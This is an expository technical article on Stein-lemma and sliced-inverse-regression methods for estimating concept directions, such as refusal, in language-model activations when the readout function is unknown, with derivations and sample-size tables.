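# Stein-based sufficient dimension reduction for finding concept directions in language-model activations when the readout function is unknown

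## The problem: finding a direction when the readout function is unknown

Sufficient dimension reduction is a branch of statistics that replaces many input variables with a few weighted sums of them, while keeping all the information the inputs contain about an outcome. Many of its methods don't require a formula for how the outcome depends on those sums, and some of the best known use Stein's lemma, an identity about Gaussian variables.

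This problem arises in language models, which represent a piece of text as thousands of numbers. Researchers want to know which weighted sum of those numbers is associated with a behaviour such as refusing a request. No published study appears to have tested the whole family of estimators on a large model's activations where the correct direction is known, so an assessment has to combine theory with partial measurements.

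### Activations, probes and directions

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No single coordinate is special, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. That is one reason to look for directions rather than individual coordinates.

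An activation h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token. To predict how a model will respond, researchers often take h at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole prompt but has not begun its answer. They then train a probe, which *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) describes as a lightweight classifier or regressor on frozen activations. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the coordinates of h, and its weights form a direction.

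In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation for why a concept might correspond to a direction. They call a concept linearly represented if switching it from off to on, with all other concepts held fixed, always moves the vector in the same direction, whatever values the other concepts have. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, they prove that the training objective and gradient descent together favour such representations.

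Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue from architecture instead: a transformer's last step is a linear map from activations to token scores, so a linear map must be able to recover any information that passes through it. As a check, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear final step. That final step reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Their argument thus covers information that the model itself reads out linearly, but many nonlinear steps lie between an activation and a completed refusal.

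### What lies between an activation and a refusal

Refusal is a good running example. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and 2,048 coordinates per activation. A second call to the same model graded 235 answers as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as refusals. Kazei then trained a logistic-regression probe on last-token activations to tell refusals from wrong answers. Given one of each, the probe ranked the refusal higher about 94% of the time. Its accuracy was 7.4 percentage points above that of the best predictor built from features of the question alone, so the activation carries information beyond those features.

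Here h is the activation and y is the label, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. The link function g maps a projection of h to the expected value of y. Nobody designed g, and nobody can write it down.

Even at the last layer, h determines only the scores for the first token of the answer. The model then writes up to 64 tokens, feeding each one back in, and the judge grades the whole text. Kazei pushed activations along candidate refusal directions until every answer began with a refusal opener, but the judge classified only about a third of those answers as refusals. Forcing the opening token without changing the activation gave the same rate. At earlier layers, h at the last token does not determine even the first token's scores, because the remaining layers also use the activations at other tokens.

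Kazei always took the most probable token. Deployed models usually sample, and Larsen (2025) measured the effect in *The Instability of Safety*. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in sampling), with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts changed label at least once among refuse, partial and comply. At temperature zero, where sampling plays no part, 5–12% still did, partly because of floating-point noise in the hardware and partly because of the judge. Two judge models with the same written rubric agreed on 89.1% of responses. Since most responses are refusals, some of that agreement is expected by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

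For a direction β, g(t) is the average label over every prompt, sampled answer and verdict for which the projection of h on β equals t. A higher temperature or a stricter judge changes g, and a different mix of prompts can too, while β may stay the same. An estimator that recovers β whatever g is would therefore be useful.

The direction also depends on the choice of estimator. A popular one is the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Andy Arditi and colleagues used it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), with harmful and harmless prompts as the two groups. On Kazei's data, the difference of means and the logistic probe's direction are 63 degrees apart, although both were computed from the same 549 activations and labels.

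### Index models and the two central subspaces

The simplest way to formalise the problem is the single-index model:

E[y | h] = g(βᵀh)

The expected label depends on h only through the one number βᵀh, and β is the index direction. If one number is not enough, B takes the place of β. B is a matrix with d rows, one for each coordinate of h, and r columns:

E[y | h] = g(Bᵀh)

This is the multi-index model. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) defines r as the smallest number for which the equation holds, since otherwise one could add useless columns to B.

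Refusal may well need more than one direction. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts. Each set contains a question the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. The average shift in activations from the answerable prompts to the ones the model should decline is similar in direction for both kinds of refusal. At the best-aligned layer of each of six models, the cosine between the two shifts is between 0.70 and 0.79. But a probe trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts correctly (guessing gives 50%).

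Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied the dimensionality of refusal by steering, that is, by adding vectors to activations. One dimension was enough to control safety refusals, but even five did not reliably capture refusal in general contexts. These results make it rash to assume r = 1 for a dataset that mixes kinds of refusal. However, they do not measure the number of index directions, because steering tests control rather than prediction, and two average shifts can differ simply because the two sets of prompts differ in other respects.

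Both models above concern the average of y, but a label can depend on h in other ways. *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression* (Cook and Li, 2002) distinguishes two subspaces. The central subspace is the smallest subspace such that, given the projection of h onto it, the rest of h provides no further information about y. The central mean subspace is the smallest subspace such that the projection of h onto it determines the average of y given h. When both exist, the central mean subspace lies inside the central subspace.

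Suppose the judge gives a numerical score for how firmly the model refused, and the score behaves like this:

y = β₁ᵀh + exp(β₂ᵀh) · ε

Here ε is random noise with mean zero, independent of h, and β₁ and β₂ point in different directions. The average score depends on h only through β₁ᵀh, while β₂ᵀh sets the spread. Where β₂ᵀh is large, the same activation can lead to a firm refusal on one run and full compliance on the next. The central mean subspace is the line along β₁, and the central subspace is the plane through β₁ and β₂. A direction like β₂ is plausible in real models, since in Larsen's data the most common label covered 99% of runs on the average self-harm prompt but only 57% on the average copyright prompt.

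Suppose the researcher now counts every score above some cutoff c as a refusal. The chance of exceeding c depends on the spread as well as the average, so β₂ enters the mean of the new 0/1 label. More generally, Cook and Li show that the central subspace is unchanged under any one-to-one relabelling of y, whereas the central mean subspace can change with the labelling but always stays within the original central subspace. For a label with only two values, the two subspaces are the same, because the mean of a 0/1 label determines its whole distribution. They can differ for graded scores, including a three-way rubric coded 0, 1, 2.

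### What the data can and cannot pin down

When the link g is unknown, even unlimited data can identify only the line through the origin that contains β, not β's length or sign. Doubling β and stretching g to match leaves every prediction unchanged, as does reversing β and mirroring g. If g mostly rises or mostly falls, the sign is easy to restore afterwards by checking which end of the line has more refusals. The length has no meaning until g has a fixed scale.

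The freedom is larger with several directions, because for any invertible r × r matrix A, one can replace B with BA and adjust g to compensate. The data can therefore determine only the subspace that the columns of B span, not the columns themselves. For this reason, Xia, Zhang and Cai (2024), in *Differentially Private Sliced Inverse Regression*, measure error by comparing projection matrices, which are the same for every basis of a subspace. Similarly, a two-dimensional fit to refusal data is not enough on its own to identify one column as "safety" and the other as "ignorance". Son and colleagues split their two shifts into a common part and type-specific remainders, which is a reasonable choice of axes, but other axes would describe the same plane equally well.

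The data also can't be used to estimate the part of β that lies along directions in which h does not vary. If vᵀh is the same for every prompt, adding v to β shifts the projection by a constant, which g can absorb. This is a serious restriction with small samples. Kazei's 549 activations span at most 548 directions around their average, so at least 1,500 of the 2,048 dimensions have no variation in the sample. Kazei dealt with this by standardising the coordinates and keeping the 16 combinations with the largest variance before fitting the probe. This makes the fit stable but restricts it to directions within those 16 dimensions.

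A single smallest subspace may not exist. Cook and Li show that the central mean subspace exists and is unique if the possible values of h fill an open convex region, but it can fail to exist when they lie on a circle. For example, if h₁² + h₂² = 1 and the expected label is h₁², the expected label also equals 1 − h₂². Either coordinate alone determines it, but the two coordinate axes share only the zero vector, which does not. Normalisation steps in transformers put activations on curved surfaces of this kind. However, when h has 2,048 coordinates and the label depends on one direction, the alternative subspace needs the other 2,047 dimensions, so the one-dimensional subspace is still the obvious choice.

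The angle between the index direction and the difference of means also depends on the coordinates. Replacing h with Ah, for an invertible matrix A, changes the index direction from β to (Aᵀ)⁻¹β and multiplies the difference of means by A. A rotation preserves this angle, but stretching some coordinates does not. The 63-degree angle in Kazei's data therefore depends partly on the units of the activations. These units are partly an arbitrary result of training. Lee and Kondor prove that two models with identical output scores can have final-layer activations that differ by any invertible linear map plus a shift.

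### Trading an assumption about the link for one about the activations

Logistic regression, the usual probe, avoids an unknown link by assuming one:

P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α − βᵀh))

If the logistic curve is correct, the fit recovers α and β, including β's length and sign, for practically any distribution of h. *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026) covers the more realistic case where the probability is some fixed, unknown function of the inputs. The fit then gives the logistic curve closest to that function on average, and its probabilities can be badly off. For example, suppose the probability of a judged refusal levels off at one third, however strong the internal signal. Any logistic curve with a nonzero slope approaches 1, so it will overstate the probability of refusal somewhere.

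Li and Duan proved in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) that a fit with the wrong link can still recover the direction, meaning β up to a scalar multiple. Their result requires a convex loss, which logistic regression has, and a proper minimum. It also requires the linearity condition, which holds when the average of any other projection bᵀh, given βᵀh, is a straight-line function of βᵀh.

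For any candidate slope b, replacing bᵀh in the loss with its average given βᵀh does not raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex and y depends on h only through βᵀh. Under the linearity condition, that average is a constant plus a multiple of βᵀh. Some multiple of β therefore does at least as well as b, so the best-fitting slope is a multiple of β. That multiple can be zero, as it is for some symmetric links, and then the fit yields no direction.

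Without the linearity condition, the argument fails. For example, suppose the label depends only on h₁, through a curve that is not logistic, and h₂ equals h₁² plus noise. Once h₁ is known, h₂ gives no further information about the label. But a logistic fit can match the true curve more closely by giving h₂ some weight, which tilts the fitted direction away from β. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, confirm that least squares can also miss the direction when the condition fails, and they bound the resulting bias.

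The distribution of h hardly matters when the researcher uses the correct link, but a method that works for any link has to rely on assumptions about that distribution instead. Bruna and Hsu describe the Gaussian setting as this kind of trade-off, in which strong assumptions about the inputs allow very general choices of link.

For language models, making assumptions about the distribution of activations instead of the readout function has some appeal, because activations are easier to study. Researchers can collect millions of them without labels or a judge and examine their distribution directly. However, that distribution depends partly on which prompts they choose. The standard choice for refusal, a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, may produce two separate clusters, while the theory assumes a single symmetric one.

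## Estimating one direction from the covariance of activations and labels

Suppose for now that the activations h follow a single Gaussian distribution. Then, for a wide range of links, we can recover β from the covariance of h with the label and the covariance matrix Σ of h. This follows from Stein's identity.

### Stein's lemma

Let z be a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let f be a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast. Stein's lemma states that

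E[z f(z)] = E[f′(z)]

Because z has mean zero, the left side is the covariance of z and f(z). The right side is the average slope of f. A researcher can therefore estimate this slope from pairs of inputs and outputs, without knowing the formula for f.

Vershynin (2026), in *Two friendly proofs of the Berry-Esseen theorem*, derives this from one property of the bell curve φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π), which is that φ′(z) = −zφ(z). Substituting this into the left side gives

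E[z f(z)] = ∫ f(z) z φ(z) dz = −∫ f(z) φ′(z) dz

Integration by parts then moves the derivative from φ to f:

−∫ f(z) φ′(z) dz = −[f(z) φ(z)] + ∫ f′(z) φ(z) dz

The bracket is the difference between the values of fφ at plus and minus infinity, which is zero because φ shrinks faster than f grows. The remaining integral is E[f′(z)]. As a check, both sides equal 3 when f(z) = z³.

The vector form applies to a Gaussian h with covariance Σ:

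Cov(h, f(h)) = Σ E[∇f(h)]

Here ∇f is the gradient, the list of f's slopes along the d coordinates. The identity follows from integration by parts, because the gradient of a mean-zero Gaussian density is −Σ⁻¹h times the density. *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker, 2016) proves the case it uses in the same way.

Some link functions have jumps, where the derivative does not exist. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) extends the one-dimensional lemma to these functions by adding a term for each jump, equal to its height times the value of φ at that point. A step from 0 to 1 at c therefore has an average slope of φ(c). From here on, E[g′] includes these jump terms.

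### From the lemma to least squares

In the single-index model, the expected label is g(βᵀh). By the chain rule, its gradient is g′(βᵀh)β, which is a multiple of β at every h. Random variation of the label around its expected value doesn't change its covariance with h, so the lemma gives

Cov(h, y) = Σβ · E[g′(βᵀh)]

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ leaves β times a number:

Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, y) = β · E[g′(βᵀh)]

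The left side is the vector of slopes from ordinary least squares. A researcher can therefore fit a linear function to refusal labels coded 0 and 1, even though that model is wrong for binary labels, and still get the right direction with enough data. The unknown link affects only the length and sign of the estimate.

*Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (Balabdaoui and Thanei, 2016) proves the same result without assuming that the link g is smooth. The proof whitens the inputs so that their covariance is the identity matrix, then splits each coordinate into a multiple of the projection on the index direction and a remainder uncorrelated with that projection. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the remainder is also independent of the projection, so it has zero covariance with the expected label, which depends only on the projection. The covariance of the whitened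 inputs and the label is therefore a multiple of the index direction. The multiplier is the covariance of g(βᵀh) and βᵀh, divided by the variance of βᵀh. It equals E[g′] by Stein's lemma, but is defined even if g has no derivative.

Erdogdu and colleagues trace the logistic regression case of this result to Ronald Fisher in the 1930s. They credit David Brillinger with the general Gaussian version, which he derived from Stein's lemma in 1982. Duan and Li also cite a 1977 paper by Brillinger. Li and Duan's 1989 theorem then generalised the result beyond least squares and Gaussian inputs.

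Signal processing researchers arrived at the same estimator through one-bit compressed sensing, in which a device records only the sign of each measurement. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) allows noisy measurements and an unknown link, and requires of the link only that the labels correlate with the projection. Its main theorem assumes uncorrelated inputs. *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2015) then showed that least squares, with or without constraints on the solution, also works when the input covariance is unknown. *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (Yang, Balasubramanian and Liu, 2018) pointed out that Stein's lemma gives a simpler explanation of why this works.

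Erdogdu and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs, logistic regression and least squares converge to the same direction. Their proof doesn't use the relationship between label and inputs, so the two would agree even if the label depended on fifty directions. Agreement between a logistic probe and a least-squares probe is therefore no evidence that a single index direction exists. If they clearly disagree when n is very large, however, the activations aren't Gaussian.

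### Why the inverse covariance matters

Consider two features, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8. The first might be how harmful a request is, and the second how much of it is about weapons. Suppose refusal depends only on the first, so β = (1, 0).

The covariance of h with the label is proportional to Σβ = (1, 0.8). The second feature covaries with refusal only because it tends to rise and fall with the first, but this is enough to turn the raw covariance 39 degrees away from β. For a 0/1 label, the raw covariance is a multiple of the difference of means, so that estimator has the same error. Multiplying by

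Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

removes it. The first entry becomes (1 − 0.64)/0.36 = 1, and the second becomes (−0.8 + 0.8)/0.36 = 0.

Whitening the activations first gives the same answer but adds a step that is easy to forget. The covariance of the whitened activations with the label points along Σ^(1/2)β, which here is (0.89, 0.45). This direction is in whitened coordinates, so it must be multiplied by Σ^(−1/2) to return to the original ones. Using it directly in the residual stream would leave an error of 27 degrees.

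Regularisation brings back some of the error. Ridge regression, which penalises long slope vectors, replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In this example, γ = 0.2 turns the estimate 16 degrees away from β, and a very large γ returns it to the direction of the raw covariance. Erdogdu and colleagues show that a logistic probe with the same kind of penalty matches a ridge regression with a rescaled γ, so it has the same problem. Some regularisation is usually unavoidable with thousands of correlated coordinates, so many probes lie somewhere between the raw covariance and the least-squares direction.

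### The average slope as signal strength

The number E[g′] determines whether the method works at all. To compare links, let the projection βᵀh have mean 0 and variance 1.

The average slope E[g′] is φ(0) ≈ 0.40 for a step from 0 to 1 at zero, about 0.61 for g(t) = tanh(t), and zero for g(t) = t², whose slope is 2t.

The method fails when the link is a square because, as the projection increases, the label falls while the projection is negative and rises while it is positive. These trends are equally strong and equally common, so the best-fitting linear function is flat. For example, suppose βᵀh tracks how positive or negative a text is, and the label measures how emotional the model's reply is. The reply is emotional at both ends, so the label depends heavily on the projection but has no covariance with it. More data doesn't help, because the least-squares estimate shrinks to zero as n grows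 and its direction is pure noise. Estimators built on second moments can handle many symmetric links of this kind.

The covariance cancels exactly only if the link is symmetric about the average projection. If the average projection is m instead of 0, a squared link has an average slope of 2m, and least squares recovers β. Changing the mix of prompts can change m, and so make the method work or fail. Balabdaoui and Thanei prove that a monotone link always has a nonzero covariance with the projection unless it is flat. They also note that adding a symmetric function to such a link keeps the covariance nonzero when the inputs have mean zero.

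In finite samples, though, a large symmetric part of the link still makes the estimate less accurate. Balabdaoui and Thanei simulated the link kt⁴ + t³/k with ten Gaussian inputs and 1,000 repetitions per setting. For a projection with unit variance, the average slope is 3/k, which comes entirely from the second term. The first term only makes the labels vary more. The estimator did well for small k and badly for large k.

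Average slopes are comparable only between labels on the same scale. Multiplying every label by ten multiplies E[g′] by ten without making β easier to find. The tanh curve has a larger average slope than the step only because it covers twice the range. Its average slope falls to 0.30, below the step's 0.40, when it is rescaled to a refusal probability, (1 + tanh(t))/2. Plan and Vershynin use labels of −1 and 1, for which the largest possible average slope is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, reached by a noiseless step at zero. They compare the average slope to a signal-to-noise ratio.

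### How the error depends on the number of examples

A nonzero average slope guarantees the right direction only in the limit of infinite data. To see what happens with n examples, suppose Σ is known and h is whitened, with mean zero. We subtract the average label from each label, estimate β by the average of yᵢhᵢ over the sample, and then rotate the coordinates so that β lies along the first axis.

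The label depends on the first coordinate alone. The other d − 1 coordinates are independent of it, so each should have zero covariance with the label. In a finite sample they don't average to exactly zero. The product of the label and such a coordinate has variance Var(y), and its average over n examples has variance Var(y)/n. Adding up the d − 1 irrelevant coordinates gives (d − 1)Var(y)/n. The first coordinate adds a term that doesn't grow with d, which is negligible when d is in the thousands. The signal itself has squared length E[g′]², so

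relative squared error ≈ (Var(y) / E[g′]²) · d/n

*High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints* (Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina, 2014) gives the exact version. Its formula has E[y²] where this one has Var(y), because it doesn't centre the labels. For a balanced 0/1 label, E[y²] is twice Var(y), so centring the labels halves the number of examples needed.

For the balanced step, Var(y) = 0.25 and E[g′]² = 0.159, so the relative squared error is 1.57 d/n. If the behaviour instead appears only when the projection is more than three standard deviations above its mean, which happens for 0.135% of prompts, the variance falls to 0.00135 and the squared average slope falls proportionally much more, to 0.0000196. The relative squared error is then about 69 d/n.

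Many models with several billion parameters have d = 4096. At this dimension, the error is as large as the signal when n is about 6,400 for the balanced step and 281,000 for the rare behaviour. The estimate is then about 45 degrees from β in whitened coordinates. A relative squared error of 0.1 is a more useful target. It puts the estimate about 18 degrees from β, and the estimated projection then has a correlation of about 0.95 with the true one. The sample sizes for that target are as follows.

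| Threshold for the behaviour (standard deviations) | Share of prompts that show it | Average slope | Error factor (multiplies d/n) | Labelled prompts needed | Of these, prompts that show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 1.57 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24 | 2.3 | 93,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.054 | 7.6 | 312,000 | 7,100 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.0044 | 69 | 2,800,000 | 3,800 |

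A rare behaviour needs far more prompts in total but fewer examples of the behaviour (last column), because each example is more informative. The average projection among prompts that show the behaviour is 3.3 standard deviations at the highest threshold and 0.8 at the lowest. At the highest threshold, most of the effort goes into finding the examples, since the researcher must run and judge about 740 prompts for each one.

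The formula doesn't cover prompts written to provoke the behaviour. These prompts may share a topic or style that ordinary prompts lack, and the estimate will then include that difference along with β.

### Imperfect labels and unknown covariance

The table is for a perfect step, where the chance of a judged refusal jumps from 0 to 1. If it jumps to only one third, roughly the rate that Kazei found when steering towards refusal, the error factor for a jump at zero rises from 1.57 to 7.9. The researcher then needs five times as many prompts for the same accuracy.

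Judging errors reduce accuracy much more when the behaviour is rare. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers, false alarms outnumber real cases of the three-standard-deviation behaviour by more than seven to one. These false alarms are unrelated to β, so they barely change the average slope, but they multiply the variance of the label by eight. The error factor rises from 69 to about 580, so reaching the same accuracy at d = 4096 takes about 24 million prompts. For rare behaviours, reducing the judge's false alarms may be a better use of effort than collecting more data.

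The calculation also assumes a known Σ. Researchers can estimate Σ well from a large set of unlabelled activations, whereas ordinary least squares uses the covariance of the labelled sample. When n is several times d, least squares is the more accurate of the two. The simple average picks up chance correlations between βᵀh and the other coordinates, and least squares corrects for them. In the error bound of Plan and Vershynin, the noise is accordingly only the part of the label that a linear function of βᵀh can't predict. For Gaussian inputs, this makes the relative squared error of least squares about

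(Var(y)/E[g′]² − 1) · d/(n − d)

The factor for the balanced step falls from 1.57 to 0.57, so at d = 4096 about 27,000 prompts are enough instead of 64,000. For the rare behaviour, the factor falls only from 69 to 68. The denominator contains n − d because Σ has to be estimated. As n approaches d, the error grows without limit, and when n is less than d, the sample covariance has no inverse.

All these errors are in whitened coordinates, where they measure how well the estimated projection tracks the true one. Converting the estimate back to the original coordinates multiplies it by Σ^(−1/2), which magnifies errors along directions in which activations vary little. The estimate can therefore point far from β in the residual stream even when it predicts the label well.

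### Smaller samples and prior knowledge

Published datasets are often much smaller than these figures. Kazei's has 549 activations in 2,048 dimensions, and 27% of the activations are refusals. Even if the activations are Gaussian, Σ is known and the readout is a perfect step, the formula gives a relative squared error of about 6.7, which puts the estimate about 69 degrees from β. For the 16 dimensions that Kazei kept, the formula gives 0.05, or about 13 degrees, but this leaves out any part of β outside those dimensions.

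The theory allows other kinds of prior knowledge too. If only s entries of β are nonzero, Plan and Vershynin show that the number of examples needed grows with s·log(2d/s) instead of d. For 50 nonzero entries out of 4,096, that quantity is about 255. However, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so there is little reason to expect β to be sparse in them. Plan and colleagues also cover vectors that combine a few entries from a known dictionary of directions, but a researcher would need that dictionary before estimating β.

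Recovering β also makes the link g much easier to study, because g is a function of one variable once the projection is known. Balabdaoui and Thanei tested this with 1,000 examples of ten strongly correlated Gaussian inputs and a logistic link. They estimated the direction by least squares, then fitted a smooth curve to the labels against the estimated projection. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the procedure on 1,000 samples simulated from the fitted direction. The curves covered the true link well except near the ends, where examples were few. In a language model, the same plot would show whether the probability of refusal rises sharply, rises gradually or levels off below 1.

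## Grouping activations by label: sliced inverse regression and the Fisher discriminant

Least squares predicts the label from the activation. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, instead predicted the activation from the label. Because the label is a single number, predicting each coordinate of h is a one-variable regression, and averaging the activations with similar labels solves all of these regressions. Unlike least squares, this method can find several directions at once.

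### The algorithm

Sliced inverse regression has five steps:

1. Whiten the activations by subtracting their average and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2). Call the result z.
2. Divide the examples into k slices by label. Categories such as "refused" and "complied" are already slices. A graded score needs cut points, which Li prefers to place so that the slices have similar numbers of examples.
3. Average z within each slice. Call the average in slice j mⱼ, and the share of examples in that slice pⱼ.
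4. Compute V = p₁m₁m₁ᵀ + … + pₖmₖmₖᵀ, the covariance matrix of the slice means, and take the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
5. Multiply each eigenvector by Σ^(−1/2) to return to the original coordinates.

In practice it is enough to whiten the k averages, which gives the same V as whitening every activation.

Each eigenvalue, written ρ below, is the share of a projection's variance that the slices explain, so it lies between 0 and 1. The leading direction is the one whose projection is easiest to predict from the label. Li points out that this makes it a useful summary for any input distribution. To show that it is also an index direction, we need the linearity condition.

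### Why the slice means stay in the index space

Let η₁, …, ηᵣ be the index directions in whitened coordinates, and let b be any direction orthogonal to all of them. Li's proof shows that bᵀz has mean zero in every slice.

The label depends on z only through the projections ηᵀz. Given those projections, the label therefore provides no further information about bᵀz. So the average of bᵀz in a slice equals the average, over that slice, of E[bᵀz | ηᵀz]. By the linearity condition, and because z has mean zero,

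E[bᵀz | ηᵀz] = c₁η₁ᵀz + … + cᵣηᵣᵀz

for some constants c₁, …, cᵣ. The variance of a conditional average equals its covariance with the original variable, which here is bᵀz. Since z has the identity matrix as its covariance, this is

c₁η₁ᵀb + … + cᵣηᵣᵀb = 0

A variable with mean zero and variance zero is always zero, so bᵀz averages to zero in every slice. The slice means therefore lie in the span of the η's, and the last step of the algorithm turns that span into the span of the β's.

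The proof does not depend on the shape of the link. It also allows both the average and the spread of the label to depend on h, so the directions lie in the central subspace but not necessarily in the central mean subspace. However, the slice means may not span the whole index space. If the link is symmetric about the average projection, they are all zero, and the method fails just as least squares does.

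### Two labels give the Fisher discriminant

Suppose the label is 0 or 1. Let p be the share of ones, and let Δ be the difference of means. The weighted slice means must sum to zero, so they lie on opposite sides of the origin along a single line. The matrix V is then

V = p(1 − p) Σ^(−1/2)ΔΔᵀΣ^(−1/2)

which has only one nonzero eigenvalue. After the final step, its eigenvector becomes a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δ. This is also the least-squares direction, because the covariance of h with a 0/1 label is p(1 − p)Δ.

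The Fisher discriminant, which dates from 1936, looks slightly different. It is the direction that maximises the variance between the classes relative to the variance within them, and its formula is Σ_W⁻¹Δ, where Σ_W is the average covariance within the two classes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies it to language-model activations. To see that it gives the same direction, start from the fact that total variance is the sum of variance within and between classes:

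Σ = Σ_W + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

Let w = Σ_W⁻¹Δ, and multiply it by Σ:

Σw = Δ + p(1 − p)Δ(Δᵀw) = [1 + p(1 − p)ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δ] Δ

The bracket is a positive number, so multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ shows that w is a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹Δ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use the same identity in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* to recover the difference of means from a Fisher probe.

A Fisher probe trained on yes/no refusal labels is thus a link-free estimator that works under the same conditions as least squares. Running sliced inverse regression on the same labels would add nothing.

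Textbooks usually justify the Fisher discriminant differently, by assuming that each class is Gaussian and that both have the same covariance. The activations then form two clusters, but the linearity condition still holds for w. Within each class, the average of any other projection given wᵀh is a straight-line function of wᵀh, and because Σ_Ww = Δ, the lines for the two classes coincide. So the method can still work when harmful and harmless prompts form two clusters, but this argument requires the clusters to match the labels and have the same covariance.

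*Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Prendergast and Smith, 2019) describes how sliced inverse regression and the Fisher discriminant are related for any number of classes. The two methods give the same directions up to length, and Fisher's ratio of between-class to within-class variance is ρ/(1 − ρ). For a 0/1 label and Gaussian activations, the error factor from the previous section is 1/ρ when Σ is known and (1 − ρ)/ρ for least squares. The balanced step has ρ = 0.64, which gives the earlier values of 1.57 and 0.57.

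### What the unwhitened difference of means estimates

The difference of means, Δ, estimates Σβ rather than β, however many examples there are. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that Δ is parallel to the Fisher discriminant only if Δ is an eigenvector of Σ_W, and that the cosine between them is at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_W divided by the smallest. The tightest possible bound is 2√κ/(κ + 1), which still allows an angle of 79 degrees when κ is 100.

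The angle depends on how the variance along β compares with the variance along directions correlated with it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes to separate true from false statements at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. They measured the share of total variance along each probe's direction and along the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it. The table shows seven of their nine tasks. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the minimum angle there would be between β and Σβ if β were the probe's direction and the projections on the two directions had a correlation of 0.1.

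| Statements | Variance along the truth direction | Variance along the largest orthogonal direction | Angle between β and Σβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% | 5° |
| Single facts | 17.0% | 29.3% | 7° |
| Negated facts | 13.6% | 8.5% | 5° |
| Counts over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% | 11° |
| Counts over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% | 32° |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% | 30° |
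| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% | 37° |

Averaged over all nine tasks, the truth direction carried 7.5% of the variance and the largest orthogonal direction carried 26.9%. Skipping the whitening step may do little harm for simple facts, but for arithmetic a weak correlation with one dominant direction is enough to turn the difference of means far from β.

The smallest shares need some caution because true and false statements overlapped heavily on the harder tasks, and those probes may have missed whatever truth direction exists. Even 0.5% is about 20 times what a single direction would carry if the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions.

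### What graded and multi-category labels add

The weighted slice means sum to zero, so k slices can identify at most k − 1 directions. A yes/no label gives one direction, and a three-way rubric (refuse, partial, comply) can give two.

The earlier refusal score, y = β₁ᵀh + exp(β₂ᵀh) · ε, shows how the extra slices can help. Suppose the activations are Gaussian, the two projections are independent with variance 1, and ε is standard normal. Least squares on the raw score finds only β₁. If the researcher instead counts every score above 1 as a refusal, the two-slice direction is 23 degrees from β₁ in whitened coordinates, tilted towards β₂. With a cutoff of −1, it tilts by the same amount the other way, so the two cutoffs give different mixtures of β₁ and β₂.

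Using both cutoffs makes three slices. Activations in the top and bottom slices tend to have a large β₂ᵀh, and those in the middle slice tend to have a small one. The slice means therefore vary along both β₁ and β₂, with eigenvalues of about 0.29 and 0.11, and the method recovers the whole plane. A researcher with graded scores should not reduce them to yes or no before looking for directions.

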